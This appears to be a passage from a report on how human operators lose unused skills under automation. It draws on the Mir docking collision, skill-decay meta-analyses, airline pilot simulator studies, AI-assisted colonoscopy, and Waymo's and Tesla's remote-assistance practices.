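*Collision in Space*, an analysis by Stephen Ellis of NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how TORU worked. A cosmonaut inside Mir steered the cargo craft remotely with two hand controllers, one to turn it and one to move it forwards, backwards or sideways. The controllers sent radio commands to the craft's thrusters, and a television camera on the craft sent its view to a monitor in the station.

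Crews had previously taken over with TORU only within the last 200 metres. If Kurs failed more than a kilometre out, the flight rules required them to abandon the docking. In 1997 mission control wanted to find out whether TORU would work from much further away. The commander, Vasily Tsibliev, was a former military jet pilot reputed to be one of the best TORU operators. In the first test, on 4 March, he took control of an earlier Progress from eight kilometres away, but could not get the television picture on his monitor. He and his crewmates looked for the craft through the windows, and he steered it clear of the station. They guessed it had missed them by between 30 and 200 metres.

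Mission control suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the picture, so it had the radar switched off for the second test. This left Tsibliev without readings of distance and closing speed.

Tsibliev took over at six kilometres. For safety, controllers had aimed the craft a kilometre behind Mir instead of at the station, and offset it 400 metres to one side of Mir's orbit. It was closing at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. Controllers had asked Tsibliev to save fuel for a later inspection flight around the station, which gave him a reason to brake as little as possible.

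He had to judge his speed by how much of a grid on the monitor Mir's image filled. An object's apparent size doubles when its distance halves, so a distant object appears to grow very slowly as it gets closer. In the first minute after he took over, Mir's image would have grown by about 5 per cent at the planned speed and about 7 per cent at the actual speed.

The picture was also poor. The camera looked down on Mir against moving clouds, and Tsibliev recalled in NASA's *Collision and Recovery* that the station "looked very similar to the clouds below it". The camera's view was so narrow that he had to keep tilting the craft to hold Mir in the frame. Tilting looked much like sideways drift on the screen, and the thrusters that tilted the craft could also push it forward. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, waited at the windows with hand-held laser rangefinders, but the craft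 came into view too late for useful measurements.

Tsibliev realised the craft was coming in too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer past the station. The craft hit a solar array and then the Spektr module at about 3 metres per second, puncturing the hull. The crew sealed off the module in about 11 minutes. Falling pressure would have forced them to leave the station after about 28 minutes.

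If the craft covered 250 metres in 60 seconds while slowing steadily to 3 metres per second, it was travelling at about 5.3 metres per second when he began to brake, and would have needed about 365 metres to stop. Braking some 20 seconds earlier might therefore have stopped it in time, though this estimate depends heavily on the distance and time, which are approximate.

### How much lack of practice explains

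*Collision in Space* identifies three immediate causes: the initial speed was high, Tsibliev realised this late, and his final manoeuvre was wrong. Simulations after the accident showed that in many cases the craft would have missed the station if he had manoeuvred differently or not at all. Ellis also thought Tsibliev may not have had enough recent practice for the specific conditions he faced.

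Those conditions included an unfamiliar aiming point and no radar. Tsibliev could have lost the skill by June only if his simulator training had included the same kind of approach.

He had not gone four months without steering a spacecraft, either. Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir* reports that he docked his own Soyuz capsule by hand in February, after the automatic approach went slightly out of line. TORU's hand controllers resembled those in a Soyuz. The March test gave him more time at the controls, but he had no picture, so it can't have taught him much about judging speed from one. Mir had no simulator, so his last chance to practise that had been in simulator training on Earth.

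The table sets out the main factors. The last column is a judgement about each one, since nobody has tested them separately.

| Factor | Likely effect | Would recent practice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No distance or speed readings | Late realisation of the high speed | Partly, if he had practised without radar |
| Mir hard to see against clouds | Late realisation of the high speed | A little |
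| Closing speed 30 per cent above plan | Less time to brake | Only if it helped him notice |
| Unfamiliar approach path | Harder to judge the craft's motion | Yes |
| Request to save fuel | A reason to delay braking | Probably not |
| Fatigue | Poorer judgement | Not much |
| Choice of final manoeuvre | A collision instead of a possible miss | Probably |

Tsibliev was severely fatigued. He had two days of rest during four months of fires, coolant leaks and power failures, and he reported sleeping badly in the two weeks before the collision. He was also under pressure to succeed, because his pay depended on completing planned tasks and he had already failed to complete the March docking. Fatigue and pressure could have impaired even an operator whose skill was intact.

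The state of the craft may have contributed too. Discover reports that it was heavier than usual and had lower pressure than normal in its braking thrusters. A heavier craft with weaker thrusters takes longer to stop. NASA's analysis found that the rubbish on board had shifted the craft's centre of mass, but not far enough to matter. The Independent's *Nowhere to Run* reports that Russia fined Tsibliev and Lazutkin for "human error", while the two men blamed Mir's ageing hardware.

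When other cosmonauts later attempted a similar docking in TORU simulators, some missed the docking target and others hit the station. The only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. That suggests the task as designed was too hard for any operator. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the simulations put the craft's centre of mass far from its normal position, which made the craft harder to control.

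The missing speed readings are the best-supported explanation for Tsibliev's late braking. Inattention is a poor explanation, since he had been steering for about 16 minutes. Skill decay may have made his braking later or his last manoeuvre worse, but nobody measured his skill in June before the test. A company that investigates a bad remote intervention should therefore check what was on the screen before retraining the operator.

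### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers have measured skill decay since the early twentieth century, mostly by training people, testing them, leaving them without practice and testing them again. An early experiment, in 1948, tested skills that combine perception and movement after 1, 7 or 28 days without practice. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of the research, reports significant losses after 7 and 28 days.

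Researchers score performance in different units, so reviewers convert the results into effect sizes. An effect size, d, is the average score after the break minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's scores are. A d of −1 means that the average person has fallen from the middle of the group to a level that only 16 per cent were below at the end of training.

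Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from 8,719 people, covering classroom knowledge as well as physical skills. Gan and Gan cite this review for the finding that cognitive skill fades faster. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the method on studies from the same period, but only for tasks that people do with a physical movement. The second column of figures gives his results for accuracy. The number of results behind each figure is in brackets.

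| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues | Tatel, physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
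| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The figures in each row come from different studies of different tasks, so the rows don't track the same people over time. This is how the first column can show more skill lost after two weeks than after two months. Physical tasks show a clearer pattern, with little loss in the first week and a large loss after six months. Tsibliev's four months fall in the row for 91 to 180 days, where the two reviews disagree widely and have only nine results between them.

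Arthur and colleagues give the loss after more than a year as −1.4 in their summary but −1.27 in their detailed results. They also write that the average person then performed at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level. But an effect size (d) of −1.4 means that the average person scored lower than about 92 per cent of the group had originally. That could be a large or a small drop in performance, so the effect size can't be converted into a percentage of skill in this way.

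*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger analysis by Tatel and his supervisor, Phillip Ackerman, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. It treated the length of the break as continuous instead of sorting it into bands. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, while speed and measures that mixed speed with accuracy each fell by 0.06. People had lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 11 months for mixed measures and 13 months for speed.

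Tatel's thesis, on which the article builds, gives the fitted line for accuracy. After t months without practice,

d ≈ −0.25 − 0.08t

The first term is the loss the line shows at the start of the break. This loss is larger for mixed measures, at −0.58, so these skills fade more at first and then slightly more slowly. The thesis predicts the following losses.

| Months without practice | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
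|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.33 | −0.77 |
| 6 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −0.96 |
| 12 | −1.18 | −0.90 | −1.33 |
| 24 | −2.12 | −1.66 | −2.07 |

In the earlier example of a robot fleet, an operator with four hard interventions a year would average three months between them. If the robots became ten times more reliable, that average would rise to 30 months. At three months, the formula predicts a loss of accuracy of about half a standard deviation. Tatel estimates that the gains from training disappear after one to two and a half years, so by 30 months he would have lost them all. These predictions assume that he does nothing similar in between, which is too pessimistic if he also drives robots through easier situations.

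The long-term estimates are also based on little data. Of the 493 breaks in the thesis, more than a quarter lasted two days or less, and only 14 lasted longer than a year. The length of the break explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between results for accuracy, and 5 per cent for speed. Two skills can therefore fade at very different rates over the same number of months.

The formula would give Tsibliev a loss of accuracy of a little over half a standard deviation after four months. He probably lost less, because he had years of experience as a pilot, whereas most of these experiments trained people for the experiment. In a 1979 study that Arthur and colleagues describe, people who had learned a skill before retained it better than newcomers, even though both groups had finished training at the same level.

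### Which skills fade fastest

In the results that Arthur and colleagues combined, performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviation and speed by 0.32. An operator who has not handled a jammed robot for a year may therefore work almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes, and a supervisor who only times the intervention would not notice the mistakes.

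Reviewers also distinguish closed-loop tasks from open-loop tasks. Closed-loop tasks, such as a preflight check, have a fixed sequence of separate steps. Open-loop tasks, such as keeping a moving target in view, require continuous adjustment or problem-solving. For a remote operator, the steps for taking control of a vehicle and handing it back would be closed-loop, while steering it would be open-loop.

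Most earlier studies had found that people forget fixed sequences (closed-loop tasks) sooner than continuous skills (open-loop tasks). Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with losses of 0.71 for closed-loop tasks and 1.04 for open-loop ones. They suspected that their sample explained this result, because its open-loop tasks were mostly cognitive, and cognitive tasks are forgotten faster anyway. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* again found greater losses on closed-loop tasks. Tatel found faster decay on closed-loop tasks for mixed measures but no difference for accuracy. Overall, an operator is probably more likely to forget a step in the takeover procedure than how to steer. An on-screen checklist can help with forgotten steps but not with lost judgement about when to brake.

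Skill at real work seems to last longer than skill at laboratory tasks. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world ones, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. The general figure of 0.08 a month therefore probably overstates the loss in most jobs. People also retained complex tasks somewhat better than simple ones, though many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

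A change in conditions between training and the later test may matter more than any of these. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 when conditions stayed the same and 2.07 when they changed, but only four results involved changed conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The finding is consistent with the Mir collision, where the aiming point, starting distance and available instruments all differed from those of earlier dockings. It also matters for robot companies, whose hard interventions are hard partly because they do not resemble anything the operator practised.

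### Overlearning and relearning

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to perform a recovery without an error, five more attempts would be 50 per cent overlearning. The extra practice may make the skill more automatic, so it requires less concentration, and the trainee more confident under stress. In a 1982 experiment, soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun later forgot less of the procedure.

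A 1992 analysis of overlearning studies found a moderate benefit on average. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included information on overlearning, and those involved similar amounts of extra practice. They also question the concept of overlearning, because many experiments define mastery as a single attempt without an error, yet people keep improving well beyond that point. Some of what researchers call overlearning may just be more learning. Either way, a company should not end an operator's training the first time he gets a hard recovery right.

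Besides overlearning a skill before a break, people can relearn it afterwards. This is usually faster than learning it the first time, so a short refresher can restore much of what they have lost. However, Tatel cites research on tank crews' tasks, such as operating the gun, in which simple refresher exercises often failed to rebuild the soldiers' knowledge of the procedure.

Relearning also complicates the measurements, because a person who takes a test several times after a break is practising as he does so. *Procedural skill retention and decay* therefore recommends separating what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. Suppose an operator returns to a simulator after six months, fails the first two recoveries and completes the next eight. He scores 80 per cent, but he would have failed if the first attempt had been a real emergency.

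Practice during the break seems to slow the loss considerably. Tatel found that when people had occasional chances to use a skill, their accuracy declined by 0.06 standard deviations a month less than when they had none, a difference equal to most of the average monthly loss. Only about a tenth of the accuracy results involved such practice, and there was no clear benefit for speed. Even so, the finding supports Bainbridge's proposal that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, and it suggests that this may be worthwhile even when the machine could do all the driving.

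### The missing measurements of remote operators

No published study appears to have tracked the skill of robot or vehicle teleoperators between rare real interventions, so any figure for how fast their skill decays is inferred from related tasks. Only 8 per cent of the accuracy results in Tatel's collection came from military or transport tasks.

Driving is one of the closer comparisons to teleoperation. Tatel cites a study in which motorcyclists who had taken a break from riding performed worse than those who had ridden continuously. But unlike a teleoperator, a rider feels the machine move, so the two may lose different skills.

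Surgery is closer in another way, since it requires precise hand movements, and surgeons who operate through a camera or a robot also depend on a picture. In a 2018 study that Tatel describes, trainee surgeons returning to clinical work after a period of full-time research thought they had become less proficient at complex technical skills, and their supervisors agreed. These were opinions rather than test scores, and the trainees may simply have felt less confident. When medical students were tested on first aid and basic life support two years after certification, only 5 per cent passed. That result doesn't show how many would have passed after six months, or how quickly the rest could have relearned the skills.

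A company could collect the missing evidence by training operators on a set of simulated recoveries, recording how well each performed at the end, and testing them again after 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, with the first attempt scored separately. It would also need to log every real intervention in between, because those also give operators practice. *Collision in Space* recommended continual practice and on-the-spot training for astronauts who may have to override an automatic system, but if every operator received that training, the company could not measure how skill decays without it. Repeated tests are also practice, so the company would have to test a different group of operators at each interval, and a service with ten operators would have only two or three in each group.

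## Airline pilots: which skills fade under automation

Airline pilots provide some of the evidence that is missing for remote operators. They leave much of the job to automation, so they can stop using particular skills even though they fly regularly.

The manual skills of hand-flying are scanning the instruments and moving the controls to hold a course, height and speed. The cognitive skills include tracking the aircraft's position, working out what to do next and recognising when an instrument is wrong. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' manual skills had held up well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

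### Taking the automation away

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same split in pilots who had never stopped flying. They recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown 17,844 hours on average, 623 of them in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a simulator, flying into an airport that most had never used. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, followed instructions but gave no advice.

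The researchers tested manual skill by removing the automation in stages. At first the autopilot flew the aircraft. Then the pilots moved the controls themselves, but kept the autothrottle, which manages engine power, and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Finally they flew on "raw data", using only the basic instruments. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two ever practised with the flight director off as well.

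Near the airport, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases with the autopilot on, 23 per cent when flying by hand with the flight director and 15 per cent when flying by hand on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant, and the pilots made few errors on the final approach. They did worse in the missed approach, the climb away from the runway after abandoning a landing. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues concluded that manual skills were rusty but largely intact.

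The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves it on to each new leg of the route. They had to use radio beacons and a paper chart instead, which none of them ever practised. They could still work the equipment, as 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but they lost track of the flight's progress. Four never started a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, most of them by several miles, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

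The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have announced faults, then made three instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| | Altimeter lagging | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked on the problem | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
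| Strayed off altitude or heading, or nearly stalled | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. Their main difficulty was working out what it was and acting in time. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the faulty readings until the control column shook, which warns that the aircraft is about to stall (lose lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle). Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Seven said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others. The researchers suggested that such training might cover only a few familiar faults.

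### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight in general, or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, 12 per cent when they steered by the flight director and 7 per cent when they flew on raw data.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be perfect). Casner and colleagues took this to suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they follow the flight while the computer handles it. They found no link between mind-wandering and errors in hand-flying.

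The correlation could simply reflect distraction that day rather than a loss of skill, because the thoughts and the navigation errors came from the same session. However, pilots whose minds wandered more over the whole session also had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed, with a correlation of 0.76. Pilots are unlikely to daydream through a stall warning, so this result fits a lasting loss of skill better. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only 16 pilots. The true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

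Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much of each skill they had lost.

### Evidence that hand-flying suffers too

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline fly a simulator approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then abandon the landing. An examiner rated 22 per cent of them as tolerable but notably weak. In the previous month, the pilots had flown between zero and ten extended approaches by hand, with an average of three.

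After allowing for total flying hours, pilots who had recently hand-flown more approaches held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 with variation in speed). Career hours in less automated aircraft had no significant link with flying accuracy, though pilots with more of those hours made gentler control movements in parts of the task. Ebbatson concluded that manual skill depends more on recent practice than on long experience.

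His statistics support this less firmly than they appear to. He reports 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for career experience, but he used a more lenient test for recent practice. A correlation of about −0.38 has a p-value (the chance of a result that strong if there were no real relationship) of 0.005 for recent practice and 0.010 for career experience. Under the stricter test, only five of the 12 remain significant. With more than 70 measures, about four would pass by chance. The airspeed result is one of the five, and the only one that concerns how accurately the aircraft flew. Skilled pilots may also choose to fly by hand more often, in which case the skill would explain the practice.

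Airline schedules give long-haul crews far fewer landings than short-haul crews, so comparing the two depends less on pilots' choices. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and low cloud, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives the averages for each group.

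| Group | Age | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The strongest predictor of performance was whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul, and the long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams. The captains did no worse than the first officers, which suggests that age and time since flight school did not cause the differences.

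Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared the two extreme groups in an earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, which was probably based on some of the same pilots. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences, while two of 30 short-haul first officers did.

The long-haul pilots flew an Airbus A340, which weighs over four times as much as the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but the researchers acknowledge that the difference between them could have affected the results.

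### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they set different standards. Casner and colleagues counted an error on the approach beams only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Kirchner applied the licensing limit, which is much tighter, at one dot from the centre. A pilot could therefore fail Haslbeck and Kirchner's test without making an error by Casner and colleagues' standard. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also used a licensing standard, and found that 30 airline pilots fell below it on basic manoeuvres without automation.

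The studies also recruited pilots differently. Casner's 16 pilots were paid volunteers, who may have been more confident than average, whereas the European airline rostered randomly chosen pilots for the test. Only two of Casner's pilots practised raw-data flying, so Casner and colleagues had little chance of detecting a benefit from it. Ebbatson's pilots had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator, which may have refreshed their skills and hidden some of the decay.

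Some of the difference may come from technique. *Stirring the Pot* reports that 78 per cent of short-haul pilots kept correcting their height on the approach, compared with 57 per cent of long-haul pilots. The others tended to hold a small, steady error, which takes less effort. That might be a reasonable way to fly, but the researchers had asked the pilots to be as accurate as possible.

None of the European studies tested whether pilots could navigate without a computer or diagnose a false instrument, so they cannot show that manual skill fades faster than cognitive skill. Casner's experiment tested both, and the difference it found between manual and cognitive skill agrees with reviews of skill decay in other work. But its pilots had practised hand-flying at least occasionally and had not practised beacon navigation at all, which may explain part of the difference. Most likely, hand-flying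 becomes less precise without practice, while pilots practise less often against lapses in thinking, which lead to larger errors.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the two co-pilots at the controls had to fly by hand at high altitude. Their control inputs destabilised the aircraft, it stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

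France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and never diagnosed the stall. It listed a lack of training in high-altitude manual flying as one of the factors. Other organisations also contributed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that Airbus and Air France already knew about the problem with the airspeed probes and had begun to modify them, but had not yet modified those on this aircraft. The European regulator had decided not to require the change.

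Like the Mir collision, the accident is weak evidence of skill decay, because the pilots may never have learned the skill they needed. Its similarity to Casner's airspeed test is more informative, because in both cases pilots had to work out what was wrong from misleading instruments while flying by hand. Practice at the controls alone would not have taught them to do that.

### Doctors who began using AI

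A study of colonoscopy suggests that automation can also affect perceptual judgement. In this procedure, a doctor watches video from inside the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. Once introduced, the software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

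The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the software throughout, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06, so the doctors may have mainly missed smaller or less dangerous growths.

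Disuse doesn't obviously explain the decline either, because the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without the software in the second period, far more practice than a long-haul pilot gets at hand-flying. They may instead have changed how they searched. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI assistance, and suggested that they were waiting for the software's marks. If that habit carried over to examinations without it, detection could fall within weeks even though the doctors' ability was intact.

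Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter with the same title as the study, objected to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They argued that doctors were redirecting their effort to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software fails or gives misleading results. They recommended practising regularly with the software switched off and recording performance with and without it separately. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that only rigorous trials could establish whether the effect was real.

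### What a remote operator would need to practise

A remote operator also has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. If a delivery robot stops and its wheels appear to be spinning, the cause might be ice, a kerb under the chassis or a faulty sensor registering movement that isn't there. If an instructor says the robot is caught on a kerb and asks the trainee to back it off, the trainee gets useful practice in steering but none in diagnosis.

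Planted help requests could give operators practice in diagnosis if the requests left out the software's explanation of the fault and operators had to name the cause before choosing a response. Some exercises should include a false reading, such as a frozen camera picture. The faults would also have to vary, since practice with puzzling instruments did not help Casner's pilots. Operators who usually approve the software's suggested path could sometimes choose a path before seeing the suggestion, much as van de Sande and colleagues propose for doctors.

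Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots could maintain their cognitive skills by following the automation more actively, though they question whether people can get better at this. An operator on watch could try this, but an operator on call could not and so depends more on exercises.

Remote operators still need to practice steering separately, perhaps more than pilots do. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for manual skill assumes thorough initial training, and the pilots they tested had thousands of hours of experience. A remote operator who learned to drive a robot in a few weeks has much less training and experience to rely on.

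People can get some of that practice on the job, if employers don't discourage it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that airline pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in their employers' flight-data monitoring. Remote operators might leave the automation in control for the same reason, since the company can record their every command.

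## Waymo and Tesla: remote assistance, remote driving and the skills each keeps in use

One way to stop operators losing a skill is to design the job so that they never need it. Waymo has almost done this with remote driving. Its remote operators respond to requests from its driverless taxis but do not steer them. Tesla's operators also mainly respond to requests, but they may drive a car themselves when nothing else works. Both companies described their systems in letters to Senator Markey, Waymo in February 2026 and Tesla in March.

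### What the operators may do

When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a request to a pool of agents, and the system picks a free one certified for that type of request. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car keeps driving itself meanwhile. The simplest requests are about whether anyone is in the car or it is clean. In harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The software compares this path with what the sensors detect, and can delay or refuse it. In one example Waymo cites, the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

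On 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A senior team, all in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the senior team can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. When Waymo wrote to Markey, nobody had used the tool outside training.

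Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Its operators watch a queue of help requests from cars and passengers, and connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. They can give the car advice, change its path or nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, an operator may take direct control and drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says in one part of its letter that an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. Direct control is meant for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

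| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors cars between requests | No | No, only the queue of requests |
| Influence on the car's path | Suggests a path, which the car may refuse | Gives advice or changes the path |
| Most direct control | Prompts a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Drives at up to 10 mph |
| Use of that control | Never outside training | "Rare cases", with no figure |
| Typical one-way delay | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Not given |

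These limits applied in February and March 2026. Tesla's letter indicates that its operators in Austin are on call, but the newsletter Changing Lanes describes them as monitoring the fleet and stepping in when cars get stuck, which would put them on watch. The newsletter adds that the details are opaque.

### The case for answering requests only

An on-call agent does not have to keep watch for problems, because the car alerts him and the request stays with him until he deals with it. Each request is also short and shows a new scene, so the work is less monotonous than supervising one car for hours.

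The car is also supposed to stay safe whatever the agent does. Waymo says that its agents play no part in avoiding collisions and that the software usually works out what to do before they answer its question. Aurora makes the same argument for its trucks, which should be able to pull off the road safely if nobody responds to a request. A Waymo agent who is looking at a phone would probably leave a taxi waiting too long, whereas the safety operator in Tempe was the last defence against a collision and had a few seconds to act.

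The argument also applies to skill. An agent who never drives remotely has no remote-driving skill to lose, so he cannot end up like Tsibliev, who had to steer by television four months after his last simulator session. He does need to read street scenes, and he practises that on every shift. Giving the hardest cases to a small senior team also lets each member see more of them.

Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Its agents were answering requests during those miles, so their mistakes cannot often have caused serious crashes. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and it does not count mistakes that led only to a traffic violation or a near miss. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the agents were assisting, not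 driving. It judged this by an industry consortium's guidance, and Aurora says it led the work on the consortium's definitions.

Changing Lanes defends Waymo by comparing its agents to air traffic controllers, who also guide vehicles without steering them. Unlike controllers, Waymo's agents do not monitor vehicles continuously, and for that reason Waymo's head of operations, a former naval aviator, rejects a similar comparison with airline dispatchers.

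### Koopman's and Cummings's objections

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, accepts that Waymo's agents do not steer but argues that they still do part of the driving. If an agent tells a car the colour of a traffic light and the car acts on the answer, the agent has done part of a driver's job. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman says that this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo had told a Senate hearing that an agent's answer was "just one additional input". Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a car requesting help drops for a few tens of seconds to Level 2, the industry's term for automation that a human driver must supervise.

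Koopman does not object to remote staff, but he disputes the claim that they have no role in safety. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he writes that nobody should have been scandalised to learn that cars run by Cruise, another robotaxi company, needed frequent human help. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he calls the safety case for on-demand hints "fundamentally broken" and accuses companies of using it to avoid responsibility for removing safety drivers too early. Waymo's crash record is some evidence that it did not remove its safety drivers too early, but the record does not settle who is responsible when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

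Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* replaces the division between assistants and drivers with six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. An agent who tells a car whether a light is red is a decision-maker. The agent needs neither long vigilance nor steering skill, but must correctly judge a scene first seen a few seconds earlier. The case for on-call work shows that the agent can do without vigilance and steering skill, but not that the agent judges such scenes correctly.

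Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, is more worried about remote driving. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), she compared remote control of a car to an extension cord and said that American drone operations had "underscored in blood" the problems it brings. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she warns that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could cost lives. Delays matter more for Tesla's last-resort remote driving than for Waymo's routine remote assistance, but agents at either company can be under stress.

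Cummings told Physics Today that when her team measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving, it dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were driving the car themselves. This suggests that controlling a car is not enough to keep someone alert. However, the drop does not prove that the drivers missed more hazards, and an agent's day is more broken up than a four-hour drive.

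### The numbers that companies withheld

Much of this dispute depends on how often operators intervene and how often they are wrong. All seven companies refused to give Markey their intervention rates, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo said requests per mile had fallen, but that the raw number was not material because its software resolves most requests alone. May Mobility said companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead. Those are reasonable objections to ranking companies by a single number, but Waymo could still publish how many answers its cars acted on.

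Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty. Outsiders cannot tell how many requests the cars send over those 340 miles, or how many of those requests are hard.

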